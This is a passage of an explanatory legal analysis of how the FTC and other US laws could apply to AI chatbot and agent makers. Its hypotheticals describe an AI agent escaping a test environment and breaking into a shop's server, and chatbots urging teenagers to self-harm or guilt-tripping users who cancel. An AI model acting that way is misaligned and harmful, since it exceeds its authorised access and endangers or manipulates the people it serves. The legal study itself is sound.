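A risk to health or safety can also be substantial even if the harm is rare. Beales describes a case against International Harvester, whose tractors could spray burning fuel at the driver. The accident rate was below 0.001%. The FTC decided that the company's silence about the danger wasn't deceptive, because the tractors were reasonably fit for use. But it found the silence unfair, because the injuries were severe, a warning would have cost very little, and farmers had no other way to learn of the danger. If a chatbot had 100 million users and seriously injured 0.001% of them, it would injure 1,000 people.

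**Emotional harm.** In its 1980 letter, the FTC said that emotional harm "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". A footnote allowed for extreme cases in which someone could clearly demonstrate tangible injury, and gave harassing late-night calls from debt collectors as a comparison. The FTC would therefore have difficulty suing over a chatbot that was merely rude, creepy or upsetting, but it would have a better case if the distress led to medical treatment, self-harm or lost wages.

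### When the injured people aren't customers

The people an AI company injures may never have used its product. Two appeals court decisions suggest that this doesn't prevent an unfairness case.

Accusearch sold people's telephone records through its website, Abika.com. Outside researchers obtained the records for the company, almost inevitably through fraud or theft. According to the FTC (2008), the trial judge found that some of the people whose calls appeared in the records faced serious danger from stalkers and abusers, and that others had to pay to change telephone companies or improve their security.

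Accusearch argued on appeal that it had broken no other law, but in *FTC v. Accusearch Inc* (Hartz, 2009), the Tenth Circuit held that a practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it. This helps the FTC with AI, since few laws deal specifically with chatbots or agents. The decision is weaker authority on emotional harm. The FTC had argued that people suffered emotionally, and Accusearch didn't challenge that part of the case on appeal, so the court didn't have to decide whether distress alone would have been enough.

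The second case concerned Qchex, a website that let people create and send cheques. Qchex did little to verify that users owned the accounts they were drawing on. According to Judge McKeown (2010) in *FTC v. Neovi, Inc*, over six years the company froze more than 13,750 accounts for fraud, after they had been used for cheques worth over $402 million. The victims included the University of Chicago, Goldman Sachs and the FTC itself.

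Qchex blamed the fraudsters, but the Ninth Circuit held that a company can be responsible for an injury if its own conduct contributes to it and the injury is a "predictable consequence" of that conduct. The FTC didn't have to prove that Qchex actually knew about the harm, though there was plenty of evidence that it did. It was also no defence that the victims might have lost money to someone else anyway.

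Federal trial courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, have to follow the Neovi decision. But Qchex made the fraudulent cheques itself and had received thousands of complaints. An AI company could argue that it was less involved and had less warning.

### Poor security and untested software

Three later cases are closer to the problems of AI companies because they concern technology that was badly secured or poorly tested.

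**Wyndham (2015).** Hackers broke into the computer systems of Wyndham, a hotel company, three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they stole the payment details of more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The agency alleged that Wyndham had stored card details in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls properly.

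Wyndham replied that it was a victim too. The Third Circuit let the case continue because a company can be responsible for a crime that it should have foreseen and could have made harder to commit. Wyndham also complained that the FTC had never told businesses exactly what security the law required. The judges decided that the company had fair notice because the statute called for comparing the likely harm with the cost of better security. After the second break-in, Wyndham had good reason to expect that a court might find its precautions inadequate. The company settled before the FTC's allegations were tested at trial.

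**D-Link (2017).** The FTC alleged that D-Link sold routers and internet cameras with basic security flaws, such as built-in passwords that anyone could look up. But the agency didn't identify any person whose private information a hacker had taken. A federal judge in California dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had described only a possibility of injury.

The judge in the D-Link case let the FTC rewrite its unfairness claim, and suggested that people who paid for a secure camera and got an insecure one might have lost money. The FTC relied on its deception claims instead and settled in 2019. Other judges don't have to follow the ruling, but AI companies would cite it if the FTC sued over a danger that hadn't yet hurt anyone.

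From 2012 to 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the company hadn't tested the software's accuracy before using it, had fed it poor-quality photographs and had done too little to train its staff. The software wrongly matched thousands of people. Employees followed customers around shops, accused them in front of others and called the police. In one case they searched an 11-year-old girl.

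The FTC treated these practices as unfair because shoppers didn't know the system was monitoring them and so couldn't avoid it. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to stop using facial recognition for security for five years.

The Rite Aid case is the closest thing the FTC has to a precedent on careless use of AI. It suggests that a company can't protect itself by never measuring its error rate. But the company settled, so no judge decided whether humiliation counts as substantial injury or how much testing the law requires.

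### Example: a companion chatbot and a teenager

Suppose a 15-year-old spends several weeks talking to a companion chatbot that plays an older friend. She tells it that she hates her body. It encourages her to stop eating and later to hurt herself, and she ends up in hospital.

Kentucky makes similar allegations in its lawsuit against the maker of Character.AI. The complaint describes conversations in 2025 in which chatbots encouraged users, some of them allegedly children, to starve or injure themselves (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). Oberoi couldn't reproduce the behaviour in October 2026, after the company had added safeguards.

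In the imaginary case, the FTC would probably argue that the unfair practice was the company's decision to offer the chatbot to teenagers without adequate testing or protection, rather than any one conversation.

**Did the company cause the injury?** Under Neovi, a company can be responsible for an injury that has more than one cause. This matters because the company might argue that the girl was already ill and that school, family and social media all played a part. Internal records could be decisive. If staff had already seen 40 similar conversations, another was predictable. The FTC would have a much weaker case if this was the first such conversation among millions and the company had tested carefully.

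The company could also point out that the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a writing tool. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson had objected to punishing the developer of a general tool because other people might use it to deceive. But Rytr's users would have had to post the fake reviews themselves. In the teenager's case, the dangerous advice came from the chatbot itself, and nobody misused it to hurt someone else.

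**Was the injury substantial?** The hospital stay would easily meet this test, because physical injury and medical costs both count. The FTC would have more trouble if the girl had felt miserable or become attached to the chatbot but hadn't needed treatment. It might still count the money she spent on the app, but it would have to explain why the purchase was a loss.

**Could she have avoided it?** She could have closed the app, and her parents could have taken away her phone. The FTC generally respects consumers' choices, even unwise ones. Beales says, for example, that the FTC shouldn't ban fast food or fast cars just because they can hurt people.

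However, a teenager in distress is in a different position from an adult who orders a hamburger. The FTC has long recognised that some people are especially vulnerable to pressure. In 1973 it settled a case against Philip Morris over free razor blades, which the company had distributed in a way that could let small children get them. A 15-year-old can understand danger better than a small child, but may not realise that a friendly chatbot is giving her dangerous advice. Her parents may not know that she is using it.

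Avoidability would also depend on the product's design. If parental alerts were on by default and the parents had deliberately switched them off, the company could argue that they had a real choice. A warning deep in the terms of service would be much less persuasive. For an adult user, the FTC would need stronger evidence, such as signs that the chatbot had manipulated someone who was obviously unwell.

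**Do the benefits outweigh the injury?** Many people enjoy companion chatbots, and some say they feel less lonely. The company would want to count all those benefits. The FTC would answer that the injury should be weighed against what users would lose if the company fixed the problem.

Suppose, for example, that 500,000 teenagers use the chatbot, and that a system to detect talk of self-harm and respond with crisis support would cost $1 million a year, or $2 per teenager. If it prevented 50 serious injuries a year, the cost would be $20,000 per injury prevented. The FTC would also have to consider that the system would interrupt some harmless conversations, such as a role-play about a sad novel. But it would be hard to argue that the expense and interruptions outweighed preventing 50 serious injuries.

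The comparison would be closer if the only effective solution were to exclude teenagers altogether, because those who used the chatbot safely would lose access too. In its 1980 letter, the FTC also promised to consider whether a remedy would discourage innovation.

A company may restrict a risky product voluntarily. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that Character.AI has restricted minors' access to some features. Forty attorneys general warn that the restrictions are incomplete and that a buyer of the bankrupt company could reverse them. The restrictions suggest that limiting access was possible, but they don't prove that the company acted unfairly before introducing them.

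### Example: an agent escapes from a test

Suppose the AI company that accidentally left a test system connected to the internet had never promised to isolate its models. An agent under test finds the connection, enters an online shop's server and opens the records of 200 customers. Staff notice after four hours and stop it. Nobody seems to have copied or misused the data.

The shop's 200 customers are the best candidates for the consumers here. They have no relationship with the AI company, but most of the people whose records Accusearch sold had no relationship with Accusearch either.

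It is less certain that the shop itself counts as a consumer. Small businesses can be consumers, and the Neovi court listed businesses and public agencies among the victims. But there were many individual victims too, so the judges didn't have to decide whether injury to large organisations alone would have been enough. In a case about the Hugging Face break-in, the FTC would have a stronger argument if it could show injury to the platform's users as well as to the company that runs it.

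**Is research commerce?** Section 5 covers acts and practices "in or affecting commerce". The AI company might argue that it was doing research and had sold nothing. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that three sets of incidents made public in July and August 2026 appear to have happened during evaluations, not ordinary commercial use.

That argument would probably fail for a company such as OpenAI, which tests models because it intends to sell them. The law covers practices "affecting" commerce, not only sales, and an agent that enters a shop's server affects the shop's business. A university or a government laboratory might fall outside the FTC's authority because it doesn't operate for profit.

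**Who caused the break-in?** In Wyndham, criminals exploited the company's poor security and caused its customers' losses. In this case, no criminals were involved, and the AI company itself built the agent, started the test and left the connection open.

An unfairness case is easier to bring than a prosecution for hacking. According to Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, prosecutors under the main federal hacking law must show that a person knew the access was unauthorised, and nobody at the AI companies appears to have told agents to attack outsiders. For unfairness, the FTC needs to show only that the injury was a predictable result of the company's conduct.

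A company may have been surprised the first time an agent escaped. One lawyer told Johnson that after a second, third or fourth incident in the industry, companies can no longer say they didn't know it could happen. He was discussing the hacking law, but his point applies at least as well to unfairness. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports a similar argument about negligence lawsuits, that the more often agents break into other systems, the easier it becomes to call the next break-in foreseeable.

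Ferguson went further in September 2026, according to Zweifel-Keegan, comparing an agent to a tool and suggesting that nobody would blame a tool for doing what someone told it to do. The comparison isn't exact, because the agent in this example did something nobody had asked for. Even if an agent is a tool, a company can still be careless with it.

The FTC would have the most difficulty showing that a contained incident was likely to injure anyone. The agent opened 200 records, but the customers may have lost nothing.

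| What the agent did | How strong is the evidence of injury? |
|---|---|
| It entered the server but opened no records. | Weak. The shop may have paid for an investigation, but its customers were probably unharmed. |
| It opened 200 customers' records. | Uncertain. It would matter whether they contained names and addresses or, say, medical details. |
| It deleted orders and closed the shop for two days. | Strong. The shop lost income and customers didn't get their goods. |

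The FTC could rely on the word "likely" in the test. The Third Circuit accepted in Wyndham that a practice can be unfair before it causes injury. The FTC's commissioners went further in a 2016 case against the medical laboratory LabMD, deciding that a small chance of a very large injury could be enough. An appeals court later threw out their order as too vague.

But courts ruled against the FTC in D-Link and, at first, in its case against Kochava, which sells location data from mobile phones. In 2023 a federal judge in Idaho dismissed the Kochava complaint because the FTC hadn't shown a significant risk that Kochava's customers would use the data to harm people. He let the case go ahead in 2024, after the FTC added more detail.

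The answer may depend on whether the judge looks at one test or at the whole testing programme. Suppose the company runs 10,000 such tests a year, one test in 100 results in an escape, and one escape in 20 exposes somebody's private data. The chance that any particular test exposes data is only one in 2,000, but the company should expect about five exposures a year. The FTC would therefore want records of every escape, including those that did no damage. The document demands of October 2026 cover security incidents and safeguards, according to Curi, so they may produce that kind of evidence.

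**Could the victims have avoided it, and was the risk worthwhile?** The shop's customers couldn't have avoided the break-in because they didn't know about the test. The AI company might blame the shop for poor security, but that would be a weak defense against the customers' claims.

The company could reasonably argue that testing an agent's hacking skills protects the public by revealing dangerous abilities before release. But it could have kept most of that benefit while disconnecting the test system from the internet. Its argument would be stronger if a realistic test needed internet access and the company had watched the agent closely throughout.

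### Is the FTC writing AI safety rules?

Some people object that unfairness lets the FTC make AI policy one company at a time. The agency accuses a company of having poor safeguards, the company settles, and lawyers advise other AI companies to adopt whatever the order requires. No one outside the FTC votes on the new standard, and a court may never review it.

Zweifel-Keegan thinks this is starting to happen. He argues that Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a "de facto federal standard", under which businesses will need detailed records of who gave an agent a task and what limits they set. No law or FTC rule spells out this requirement, and Ferguson rejects detailed European-style rules.

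A related complaint is that the law is too unclear for companies to follow. Averitt (2024) writes in *Draft for an FTC Policy Statement* that the lack of a more precise definition of unfairness has created difficulties. For example, an AI company might reasonably ask how many tests it must run before releasing a chatbot, but Section 5 doesn't specify a number.

The FTC can reply that Congress made the law general on purpose. In 1914, lawmakers decided that listing every unfair practice would be an "endless task" because businesses would keep finding new ones. They couldn't have predicted companion chatbots or websites that sell telephone records. In Accusearch, which involved such a website, Hartz held that the FTC could act against unfair practices that more specific laws hadn't yet covered.

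The three-part test also gives companies more protection than the objection suggests. The FTC can't require a safeguard merely because its commissioners favor it. If a company contests the case, the agency has to prove every part of the test, and judges sometimes reject its claims, as in D-Link. But a company gets that protection only if it is willing to litigate, and many prefer to settle.

The reply therefore makes a stronger case that the FTC may bring these cases than that they are a good way to regulate AI. A case can establish that a company should have disconnected a test system or acted on repeated warnings about self-harm, but it is a poor way to decide how every company should test its models, especially for dangers that haven't injured anyone yet. In August 2026, the Georgetown scholar Wilf-Townsend made a similar point about state consumer-protection laws, saying that it makes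 sense to use flexible laws to investigate agent incidents but that more specific AI laws are still necessary (MLex, 2026).

Standards made through settlements can also disappear when the FTC's leadership changes, as the Rytr order did.

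## Which other laws can the FTC use against chatbot makers?

Besides Section 5, the FTC enforces three laws that matter for chatbots. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects the data of children under 13. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) covers subscriptions. A company can owe a fine for its first violation of any of these laws. But none of them deals with dangerous advice to a 15-year-old or an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers, so the FTC would have to rely on Section 5 in those cases.

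A specific law can expose companies to a financial penalty for each breach. In a letter drafted for makers of "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, FTC staff warn that unfair or deceptive practices may lead to legal action and court injunctions, while breaches of the Take It Down Act may bring penalties of up to $53,088 each. The same maximum applies to COPPA, according to the law firm Finnegan.

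The FTC can seek these fines because Congress told it to treat a breach of any of the three laws as a breach of an FTC rule. The agency must show that the company knew its conduct was illegal, or that the circumstances implied it knew. A large company with its own lawyers would find it hard to argue that it didn't know.

### When COPPA applies

A company must follow COPPA if its website or online service is directed to children under 13, or if it has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child that young. It must then tell parents what it collects and get their "verifiable" consent before it collects, uses or discloses the information. The company has to use a method likely to reach a real parent, such as a card payment or a signed form, rather than a box that anyone could tick.

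An age limit in a company's terms doesn't settle whether its service is directed to children, because the FTC also considers the subject matter, characters, advertising and actual users. A companion app full of talking cartoon animals might be directed to children even if its terms required users to be at least 13, while a general assistant that writes emails and computer code probably isn't.

COPPA is a privacy law, so it does little to restrict what a chatbot tells a child. If the parents of a nine-year-old give proper consent and the chatbot then explains how to start a fire, the company may not have broken COPPA.

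### The amended rule and AI training

The FTC approved major changes to its COPPA rule in January 2025, and most companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply. Three of the changes matter for chatbots, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children* (2025):

- **Training data.** A company needs separate parental consent to disclose a child's personal information for training or developing AI. In the commentary it published with the rule, the FTC explained that such disclosures are not "integral" to a website or online service.
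- **Retention.** A company can't keep children's data indefinitely. It must have a written policy on how long it keeps the data.
- **Voices and faces.** Personal information now includes voiceprints and facial templates, which are measurements that can identify a person. This could affect talking toys and chatbots with a voice mode.

Suppose a homework app for nine-year-olds runs on another company's AI model. The app has to send each child's question to that company, so this disclosure is integral to the service. If the AI company also wants to keep the questions to train its next model, the app needs separate consent from the parents. They can refuse and still let their child use the app.

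It is less clear how the separate consent requirement applies to a company that trains its own model on its own users' chats, because it may not be disclosing them to anyone. The company would still need parental consent to train on the chats, and the retention limit would still prevent it from storing a child's conversations forever in case they were useful for training a future model.

### A chatbot with a minimum age of 13

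OpenAI's minimum age for ChatGPT is 13. If a chatbot like ChatGPT isn't directed to children, COPPA applies only when the company actually knows that a particular user is under 13. The table shows how this rule might apply.

| User | Does COPPA apply? |
|---|---|
| A nine-year-old gives a false date of birth, and nothing else suggests her age. | Probably not, because the company doesn't know. |
| A father tells customer support that his son, who uses the chatbot, is 11. | Yes, from then on. The company must get parental consent or stop collecting the boy's data. |
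| A 12-year-old mentions that he is in sixth grade, and the company's software marks his account as probably under 13. | Unclear. The label is evidence of knowledge, but it is only an estimate. |
| A 15-year-old gives her real age. | No, because she is too old. |

Chatbots make "actual knowledge" harder to define. If a girl tells a chatbot that she is eight, the company's servers store the message and the chatbot may simplify its answers, but perhaps no employee has seen it. The company could argue that a model processing the message isn't the same as a person knowing her age. The FTC could reply that the company built the system and used the information. The agency doesn't appear to have tested this argument in a chatbot case, although it asked about COPPA compliance in the 2025 chatbot study.

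The actual-knowledge test also gives companies a reason not to check users' ages, because a company that checks and discovers thousands of ten-year-olds has more duties than one that never checks. Julie Dawson of Yoti, which sells age checks, calls this the "'actual knowledge' paradox" in IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices*.

### The FTC's policy on age checks

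COPPA was a second obstacle to age checks, because a company that asked for a selfie or an identity document to find out whether a user was a child might break the law by collecting that child's data without a parent's consent. On 25 February 2026 the FTC announced that it would not bring COPPA cases over information that companies collect solely to determine a user's age.

The policy covers services for a general or mixed audience. To meet its conditions, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a company must use the data only for the age check, keep it no longer than the check requires, give clear notice, protect the data and make sure outside suppliers do the same. The method must also be reasonably accurate.

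The policy removes a reason not to check ages, but it doesn't require anyone to do so. It seems to fit a selfie taken only for an age check better than conversations, which also serve other purposes, so a company that estimates age from what people write might not be able to rely on the policy. Once a check shows that a user is 11, the company has actual knowledge and the ordinary duties begin.

The FTC's policy on age verification doesn't change the COPPA rule or bind state attorneys general, who can bring their own COPPA cases. The FTC could also withdraw the policy. However, the agency plans to review the rule to address age checks more broadly, according to Mayer Brown's *FTC Issues Policy Statement on Age Verification Technologies Under COPPA* (2026).

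### Recent COPPA cases

The FTC doesn't appear to have brought a COPPA case against a chatbot maker as of early December 2026, but several recent cases involve similar problems.

**Apitor (2025).** Apitor makes a robot toy that connects to the internet through an app. The FTC alleged that the company let a third party in China collect children's location data without telling parents or getting their consent. The settlement included a $500,000 penalty, which the FTC suspended because Apitor couldn't pay. It also requires Apitor to ensure that any outside software it uses complies with COPPA. Apitor neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the law firm Reed Smith. A toy maker that puts another company's chatbot inside a teddy bear could face the same problem.

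**Disney (2025).** Disney uploaded children's videos to YouTube without labelling some of them as made for children. According to the FTC, this allowed YouTube to collect young viewers' data for targeted advertising without parental consent. Disney agreed to pay $10 million and to review the labels on its videos. It may stop the reviews if YouTube adopts age checks that ensure compliance with COPPA. The FTC was therefore already using a settlement to encourage such checks several months before its policy.

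**TikTok (2026).** This case most resembles one against a general chatbot, because TikTok has many adult users and the government's claim concerned what the company knew. CBS News' *TikTok to pay $400 million to settle claims* (2026) reports that the Justice Department sued in 2024 after an FTC investigation, alleging that TikTok had knowingly let children open accounts and interact with adults since 2019. In August 2026 TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance, agreed to pay $400 million, subject to court approval. TikTok did not admit wrongdoing, Curi reports.

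TikTok's $400 million settlement isn't a good guide to what a chatbot maker would pay for a first breach. TikTok's predecessor, Musical.ly, was already under an order from an earlier case, and $100 million of the settlement is due only after a court cancels that order (Ortutay, 2026, *TikTok reaches $400 million settlement with Justice Department over children's privacy*).

The FTC can also combine COPPA with other laws. In September 2025 it sued the maker of Sendit, an anonymous messaging app, alleging that the company collected children's data without parental consent and deceived users about messages and paid memberships. The case was still in court in April 2026. A companion app that collected children's secrets and charged them for more affectionate replies could face a similar mix of claims.

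### The gap from 13 to 17

COPPA protection ends on a child's 13th birthday. From then on, a company can collect a teenager's conversations, keep them for years and use them to train its models without asking a parent, unless another law or its own promises prevent it. Users in the best-known chatbot cases are often too old for COPPA. For example, Adam Raine, whose parents sued OpenAI over his suicide, was 16.

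The FTC can use Section 5 to protect teenagers and has sometimes won specific safeguards for them. In a 2025 case, the maker of the video game Genshin Impact agreed to pay $20 million and to stop selling loot boxes (packages of random prizes) to players under 16 without parental consent, according to Mondaq. The FTC had accused the company of misleading players about their chances of winning and making it hard for young people to see how much they were spending. But the case also included COPPA claims about younger children, so it doesn't show that the FTC could have won a fine for the company's treatment of teenagers alone.

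A settlement that September with Aylo, which runs Pornhub, shows one way around the problem. The FTC and Utah jointly accused Aylo of doing little to block videos of child sexual abuse and other non-consensual material. Aylo had to create a prevention programme and pay a $5 million penalty to Utah. The FTC may therefore need a state as a partner to make a company pay a fine over harm to teenagers.

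A settlement also binds only the company that signs it. The makers of other games can still sell loot boxes to 15-year-olds unless another law prohibits it. Chatbot makers can find hints in these orders about how to treat 15-year-olds, but no general federal standard.

### Intimate images and the Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, has a criminal part and a part for platforms. The criminal part, which bans knowingly publishing intimate images of people without their consent, took effect at once. The Justice Department enforces it, and has won its first conviction and a warrant to seize two websites' domains, according to Mondaq.

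The FTC enforces the Take It Down Act's requirements for platforms, which took effect on 19 May 2026. Platforms must give people a way to request the removal of intimate images published without their consent. Within 48 hours of a valid request, a platform must remove the image and any identical copies it knows about.

The law covers real images, as well as any AI-made images that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real ones. It might not cover an obvious cartoon.

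The duty applies mainly to websites and apps whose main purpose is to let the public share content, such as social networks, messaging services and video sites. Just before the deadline, Ferguson sent reminder letters to 15 companies, including Alphabet, Meta, Snapchat and X (FTC, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI weren't on the list.

A chatbot that produces images in private conversations probably isn't a covered platform, because its users aren't sharing anything with the public. But if someone uses the chatbot to make a fake nude of a classmate and posts it on X, X must remove it on request. A chatbot app would be more likely to qualify if its main feature were a public feed where users posted their creations.

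The FTC has already sent warning letters under the act to 12 makers of nudify tools. It said the companies appeared to have no process for removing images from their platforms, but it did not formally find that any of them had broken the law. The act also covers services that publish or offer non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of their business, which may be why the agency thought it applied. That reasoning would be much harder to use against a general chatbot whose maker forbids these images and tries to block them.

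The FTC doesn't appear to have sued anyone under the act yet. It runs a complaint website, and in September 2026 it published an advice page, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

For a victim, the act's main weakness is that the platform's duty starts only after someone has published the image and the victim has found it. The act doesn't require an AI company to stop its model from making the image, so the FTC would have to argue that releasing a model without that safeguard was unfair or that the company had lied about its safeguards.

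### Paid chatbots and subscriptions

Many chatbots have a free version and a monthly plan that renews until the user cancels. ROSCA requires companies that sell such plans online to clearly disclose the important terms before taking payment details, get the customer's informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

ROSCA applies to an AI subscription in the same way as to a gym membership. An app would probably violate it by offering a free week with an AI companion and mentioning only in small print that it would then charge $20 a month. So would an app that let people subscribe with one tap but made them write to customer support to cancel.

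A less familiar problem arises if a user presses "cancel" and a companion chatbot begs her not to abandon it, then asks again on each of the next five screens. The FTC could argue that this isn't a simple way to cancel, much as it has objected to the number of screens in Uber's cancellation process. The company could defend a single discount offer much more easily.

ROSCA may also give the FTC a way to seek fines over false claims about a chatbot's quality or safety. In 2021 the FTC used the law against MoviePass, a cinema subscription service, alleging that it hadn't told customers about measures that stopped them from using what they had paid for. By the same reasoning, the FTC might argue that a serious known limit on a paid chatbot's safety features is an important term that the company must disclose before charging. A company would reply that ROSCA is about billing and that the FTC was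 using it to get around the lack of fines under Section 5.

Subscription cases are common, and the current commissioners support them. The FTC told the Senate in April 2026 about a $7.5 million settlement with the education company Chegg over its cancellation process and a lawsuit against JustAnswer, a website where people pay for answers. The largest case, against Amazon over Prime, included a $1 billion penalty.

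The FTC may add more detailed requirements. A federal appeals court struck down its "click to cancel" rule in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required step in writing it. In March 2026 the FTC began asking the public about a possible new rule on subscriptions. Until it adopts one, chatbot makers have to decide for themselves what counts as a "simple" way to cancel.

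## Can the FTC police what chatbots say, or displace state AI laws?

The FTC can act against false claims that a company makes about its chatbot, but it has much less power over what the chatbot says about history, politics or medicine. A chatbot maker may raise two defences: Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from liability for other people's content, and the First Amendment. Section 230 probably doesn't cover text that a chatbot writes. The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle, including to the FTC's July 2026 proposal to treat hidden political bias in chatbots as deception. In the same proposal, the FTC argues that Section 5 can override state AI laws such as Colorado's. It would probably lose that argument unless a state law forced a company to deceive people.

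### Section 230: who supplied the words?

Under Section 230, a court can't treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but usually not Meta. A company can raise this defence against the FTC and private parties, but not against a federal criminal charge.

The law defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a user and a company can both be responsible for the same text. Courts often ask whether the company contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit applied this test to Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates. The site made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, so it was partly responsible for any illegal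 discrimination that resulted. But it kept its protection for a comment box where users could write whatever they liked.

Accusearch, which sold people's telephone records, tried this defence against the FTC and lost. The Tenth Circuit held in 2009 that the company had helped develop the unlawful content by paying researchers to obtain records it knew were confidential.

Text generated by AI might fall outside Section 230, because a chatbot's model usually composes sentences that appear in neither its training text nor the user's prompt, and the company decided how to train it. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this during a Supreme Court argument in 2023. His remark wasn't a ruling, but it fits the wording of the law. A chatbot maker could still argue that other people supplied the chatbot's words, since the model learned from text by millions of people and responds to a user's prompt.

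The defence gets better as the output gets closer to a copy of someone else's work:

| What the chatbot does | Would Section 230 protect its maker? |
|---|---|
| It quotes a restaurant review word for word and links to the original. | Possibly. The reviewer supplied the words. |
| It summarises ten reviews and adds a complaint that none of them contains. | Probably not. The model supplied the false part. |
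| It plays a character that a user designed, and encourages another user to self-harm. | Doubtful. The first user described the character, but the model wrote the reply. |

A company can also win without Section 230. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in the radio host's defamation case, partly because the journalist who received ChatGPT's false answer didn't believe it and had seen warnings about errors.

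Section 230 would be an even weaker defense in some of the cases the FTC might bring after its 2026 investigation. A company's advertisements are its own words, and an AI agent that breaks into another company's server isn't publishing anything.

### The First Amendment: advertising, answers and design

The First Amendment gives advertising less protection than other speech. Under the test the Supreme Court set out in *Central Hudson* (1980), the government can ban misleading commercial speech. It needs a substantial reason to restrict truthful advertising, and the restriction must not go further than necessary. The FTC's cases against DoNotPay and Workado fall well within these limits because they concerned what the companies told customers about their products. Even Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three advocacy groups that oppose the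 FTC's July proposal, call such cases "meaningful consumer protection work".

A chatbot's answer to a question about the Civil War isn't commercial speech merely because the user pays $20 a month, any more than a book or film is because people buy it. In 2011, in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors and gave the games full First Amendment protection, although they are interactive products sold for profit. The FTC could more easily regulate an answer that recommends a partner's running shoes for a fee, because it works as an advertisement.

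**Design and content.** The government has more freedom to regulate how a product works than which ideas it conveys. Suppose the FTC sued the maker of a companion chatbot over its treatment of teenagers. An order to turn parental alerts on by default, or to stop the chatbot from sending late-night messages to bring users back, would apply regardless of what the chatbot said. A judge would be much stricter about an order that banned the chatbot from discussing suicide, because it would restrict a subject and could block a conversation about a novel or a news story.

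Many useful safeguards fall between these examples. A system that detects talk of self-harm and offers crisis support is part of the product's design, but it works by reading the conversation. The FTC would be in a stronger legal position if it required the company to test and maintain some effective safeguard but let the company choose the words.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, considered the free-speech defence in May 2025, in the lawsuit Megan Garcia brought over her son's suicide. Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that damages over a chatbot's words would violate its users' right to receive speech.

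Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but said she wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the company and its co-defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system that produces a chatbot's text. She drew on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media. The justices had said that platforms engage in expression when they choose and arrange posts, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned in a separate opinion whether this holds when a company leaves the choice to AI.

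Conway also let Garcia's product-liability claims proceed, but only where they concerned defects in the app, not its ideas or expression. Someone could therefore challenge the lack of an age check without asking the court to judge what the chatbot said.

The ruling helps the FTC less than some accounts suggest. Conway didn't decide that chatbot output is never speech, and a trial judge's ruling on a motion to dismiss doesn't bind other courts. The case settled in January 2026 before an appeals court could review the ruling.

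No later ruling appears to have settled the question. When Public Knowledge and its partners argued in July 2026 that the First Amendment protects AI output, they relied on cases about computer code, search results, video games and social media, and cited none about a chatbot. Their argument by analogy is good, because a developer decides what a model should learn and how it should respond, much as an editor decides what a newspaper should print. The analogy is weaker for an answer that the developer didn't foresee and would have tried to prevent, although users might still have a right to receive it.

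### The FTC's proposal on hidden bias

On 1 July 2026 the FTC published a draft policy statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. President Trump had required the statement in an executive order of 11 December 2025. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, he told the agency to explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to "the truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC had 90 days to do this, according to Moriarty (2026) in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, but it took more than six months.

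In the same order, Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

The FTC's theory in the draft has four steps:

1. AI companies have told the public, directly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer the technology allows. The agency cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking".
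2. Consumers reasonably believe this and rely on the answers. The FTC cites a figure that over 90% of users don't check them any further, which PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) traces to a Forbes column about Anthropic research.
3. A company secretly trains its system to put some other aim first. In the FTC's example, quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), a developer changes answers to factual questions to correct supposed "historical injustices".
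4. The company has then misled its users about something that matters to them, which is a deceptive practice.

The theory doesn't cover ordinary hallucinations, because the company didn't intend them, though it could still deceive people by understating how often they happen. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the theory extends beyond politics to changes a company makes because of public pressure or to avoid liability under state law. A chatbot that secretly favoured hotels that paid its maker would be a simpler example, because the FTC could prove the payments and wouldn't have to decide a political argument.

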